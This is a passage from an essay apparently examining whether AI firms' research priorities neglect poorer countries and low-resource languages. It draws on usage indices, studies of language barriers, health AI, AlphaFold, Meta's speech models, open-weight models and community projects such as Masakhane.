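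Anthropic publishes similar figures for Claude. Its usage index divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a score of 1 means the two shares are equal. According to Anthropic, in September 2025 Singapore scored 4.6 and Canada 2.9, compared with 0.36 for Indonesia, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. Anthropic's *Geography* reports that India still had the second-highest total use, after the United States, which accounted for 21.6 percent of all use. In a later edition, Anthropic (2026) again found large differences between countries, and most of the top tasks still involved programming, which probably favors countries with many programmers.

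Research choices can't explain most of the differences in AI use between countries. Nearly four billion people lack the electricity, connection or computing they would need to use AI at all, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* also lists weak skills, management and institutions as obstacles. Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their services in China or Russia, so low use of their products there is not evidence of whether their research suits Chinese or Russian users. Price is another barrier, since a $20 monthly subscription is a large part of an average income in Malawi but a minor expense in Singapore.

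Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025), in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, used Microsoft's data on 147 countries and economies to try to separate the effect of language on AI use from that of other factors. In places whose main language has little digital text, 9.9 percent of working-age people used AI, compared with 21.3 percent elsewhere. After they adjusted for income, electricity, internet access and age, the difference fell from 11.4 percentage points to 2.1. As a rough guide, language accounts for a little under a fifth of the gap, and the other four factors for the rest.

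A loss of 2.1 points is substantial for countries that start from 10 percent, but the estimate is uncertain. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.4 to 3.8 points, and two of the four methods Misra and colleagues tried gave intervals that included zero. They did not adjust for education, so they may overstate the effect of language. On the other hand, they classed Chad, Cameroon and the Democratic Republic of Congo as countries with a well-resourced language, presumably French. Many people there speak other languages at home, so the comparison group includes some people who face the same language barrier, which may make the effect look too small.

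How people use AI also varies with their country's income. Daepp and Slaughter (2026), in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, analysed 686,722 conversations from 2024 with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot, covering 227 countries and territories. Schoolwork was the most common purpose in two-thirds of these places, and its share of use was larger in poorer countries. Leisure use was more common in rich countries. Students may simply be the first to try chatbots in poor countries. Even so, a pupil with no textbook could gain more from a free chatbot than an office worker who uses it to shorten emails, a difference that counts of users don't measure.

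The same conversations suggest that poor performance changes how people use AI. In Africa and Asia, more people used Copilot mainly in English than you would expect from the number of English speakers, and African languages were almost absent. People who know no English presumably gave up or never started. Use grew quickly in South Korea, Thailand and Japan when models improved in Asian languages, and Microsoft thinks the improvement was part of the reason.

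### Health and the comparison with drug companies

Gnewuch and Ruas compared AI firms to drug companies, which have neglected poor people's diseases. Trouiller and colleagues found that only 16 of the 1,393 new drugs that reached the market between 1975 and 1999 were for tropical diseases or tuberculosis. A drug usually treats one disease or a few related ones, so the company can't recover its costs if people with those diseases can't pay.

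A nurse in Malawi can use a language model built for American programmers to learn the symptoms of sleeping sickness, whereas a drug for baldness does nothing for patients with the disease. Once the model exists, the company only has to cover the cost of running it. Poor patients can therefore gain much more from AI research aimed at rich customers than from drug research aimed at those same customers.

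The comparison works better for the last stage of the research. Someone has to collect local scans, test the system in local clinics and correct what goes wrong, and this costs the same however little the clinics can pay. Celi and colleagues reviewed more than 7,000 clinical AI papers from 2019 and found that about 41 percent of the datasets came from the United States and 14 percent from China. About 40 percent of the papers were on radiology, which helps only where there are scanners. These were mainly academic papers, and hospitals in rich countries have more digital records to share, so again the imbalance doesn't come from firms alone.

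Google chose to work on diabetic damage to the retina, a disease that does great harm in poorer countries, and trained its system partly on images from Indian hospitals. Its researchers then observed the system in 11 Thai clinics, where it rejected 21 percent of the first 1,838 images as too poor in quality to grade. Nurses often took the photographs in rooms that they couldn't darken. The system had performed well in the laboratory, but it left many patients without a result, and only research in the clinics could reveal why.

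Tuberculosis is a better counterexample, because it mostly affects the poor and drug companies neglected it. Several companies, including India's Qure.ai, sell software that finds signs of it in chest X-rays, and the World Health Organization recommended such software in 2021. Governments and international donors pay for much of tuberculosis care, so these companies have customers even though the patients have little money. This supports the profit route and suggests a remedy, since firms will work on diseases of the poor if somebody else pays.

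Charity can also extend the benefits of corporate research to poor people. The drug company Merck developed ivermectin for animals and earned back the cost from farmers. Since 1987, it has given the drug away to treat river blindness. An AI company can similarly offer poor users what it has built for rich ones.

### AlphaFold, speech models and open weights

DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. Determining one shape by experiment can take months or years. In 2021 DeepMind released the program's code and, with a European public institute, a free database of predictions. A year later the database held over 200 million structures, including proteins of the organisms that cause several neglected tropical diseases. By DeepMind's count, more than three million researchers in over 190 countries have used AlphaFold, about a third of them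 in low- and middle-income countries.

DeepMind had scientific and commercial reasons to work on protein prediction. The field had a respected contest in which a laboratory could prove that its methods worked, and success brought two DeepMind scientists a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Google's parent company also founded Isomorphic Labs to design drugs with the technology. DeepMind set stricter terms for AlphaFold 3, which it published in May 2024 with a limited website instead of the code. It released the code six months later for non-commercial use only.

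AlphaFold is strong evidence against the claim that corporate research benefits only the firm's customers. It doesn't remove the bias in later drug development, because a protein structure is only an early step towards a drug, and somebody still has to pay for trials. AlphaFold also depended on public research, since DeepMind trained it on structures that scientists had determined and shared over half a century, mostly with public money.

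Meta's speech models are a counterexample on language. In 2023 it released speech recognition models for more than 1,100 languages, trained largely on recordings of people reading the New Testament. Its newer system covers over 1,600, and Caciolai's team lists translation on a similar scale as part of the same programme. The work has therefore continued for at least three years. Few of these languages could ever bring in enough revenue to justify a dedicated project. But Meta runs social networks almost everywhere and benefits from understanding what people write and say on them, and adding each language costs little once the method works.

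A model can support a language and still make too many errors to serve its speakers well. Meta reported fewer than 10 wrong characters per 100 in 78 percent of the 1,600 languages. At 10 errors per 100, if they fell at random, about 41 percent of five-letter words would contain a mistake (1 − 0.9⁵). That accuracy may be enough for searching a recording but not for transcribing a patient's history. There is better evidence that people use Meta's earlier translation work. Wikipedia's editors have used its model to translate articles into languages that other tools didn't cover, and the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* relied on its test sentences in 200 languages.

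Firms also have business reasons to release open-weight models. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in 2024 that Meta didn't make its money by selling access to models and didn't want to depend on a competitor's closed system. Researchers regularly use open-weight models. Caciolai and colleagues, for example, translated their test with Google's Gemma 4 and graded the answers with an open model from OpenAI. Google has kept improving the Gemma series. In tests by Romanou and colleagues, its best score rose from 59.9 percent for the third version to 67.3 percent for the fourth.

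The best open model in that test still trailed the best closed one by 12.4 points in the original languages and 6.6 points in English. On local knowledge, the gap was 18.2 points. Open models are furthest behind on the questions that matter most to people whom the large firms overlook. They are also free only to download, and running them costs money. Gemma 4 has 31 billion parameters and, at two bytes each, takes up 62 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary phone can hold in memory.

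### Public and community alternatives

Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in 2025 to show that public institutions could build a large language model openly. They published its training data and code as well as its weights. They trained it on text in more than 1,000 languages, with about 40 percent of the data in languages other than English. The project's aims match what critics of the large firms ask for.

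Apertus did poorly, scoring 38.5 percent in the original languages, 16 points behind Meta's older Llama model of the same size and 29 behind Gemma 4, which is less than half as large. The testers were probably not biased against Apertus, since Romanou and others on the team had helped build it. But the test may have underrated it. A model had to reply with the letter of the right answer, so it could lose points for following instructions badly, even on questions it could otherwise answer. The large version of Apertus scored only half a point more than the small one, while the large Llama scored 20 points more than the small Llama, which suggests that something besides a lack of knowledge lowered Apertus's scores.

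A single first attempt can't show whether public institutions can match the firms, but it does show that choosing more languages isn't enough to serve their speakers well. For now, a Hausa speaker would probably get better answers from Google's commercial products than from a public project designed to include them.

Masakhane, a network of African researchers and volunteers, works on a much smaller budget and doesn't try to compete with chatbots. By 2020 more than 400 people had taken part, many without formal training, and produced translation tests for over 30 African languages. The participants' knowledge is hard for a distant company to replace. Romanou and colleagues, whose collection of exam questions covers 32 African languages, thank Masakhane for finding people who could contribute.

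Blasi and colleagues noticed this division of labour in 2021. Volunteers made fast progress on tasks that need small amounts of carefully checked data, such as describing how a language forms its verbs. Translation and speech need far more data and computing, and therefore more money. Together, community projects and large firms may do more for neglected languages than either would alone, though the firms can also profit from data that volunteers produced without pay.

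### Unequal access and unequal research

Most new technologies, such as electricity and mobile phones, benefit rich people first. Engineers' research priorities aren't needed to explain this inequality, which should shrink as prices fall and networks spread. But if firms design a technology mainly to solve some people's problems, other people will gain less from it even when everyone can afford it.

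A group's average gain can be calculated as the share of its members who have access to the tool multiplied by the tool's average value to those members.

| | Access | Value per user | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60% | $100 | $60 |
| Group B | 30% | $50 | $15 |
| B with research that suits it equally well | 30% | $100 | $30 |
| B with equal access | 60% | $50 | $30 |

Better research alone would close $15 of the $45 gap. If B already had equal access, the same research would close the remaining $30. Research choices will therefore matter more as access spreads, and the modest effect of language that Misra and colleagues found could grow.

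An AI tool may be worth less to one group even if firms didn't neglect that group. There may be little text in the group's language, or its diseases may be harder to diagnose. The choice of problems causes the inequality only if a firm could have served the group at a similar cost but worked on something else. Counts of users or papers can't establish that.

Daepp and Slaughter suggest treating the release of new models as a natural experiment to measure how a model's quality in a language affects its use. If a model suddenly improves in Lao but not in Khmer, and use then grows in Laos but not in Cambodia, income and internet access are unlikely to be the reason. A study within one city would be more precise. Researchers could give free access to Hausa speakers and English speakers in Kano who have the same phones and schooling, then compare how often each group solves a real problem.

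The firms' own records would show whether they could have helped more people with the same budget. Firms know what it cost to improve support for each language, how many people they expected to use it, and which proposals they rejected. Hausa has more than ten times as many speakers as Danish, so if a firm improved Danish support first when both would have cost the same, revenue would be the obvious explanation. But the firm may have helped as many people as its budget allowed if Hausa would have cost fifty times as much.
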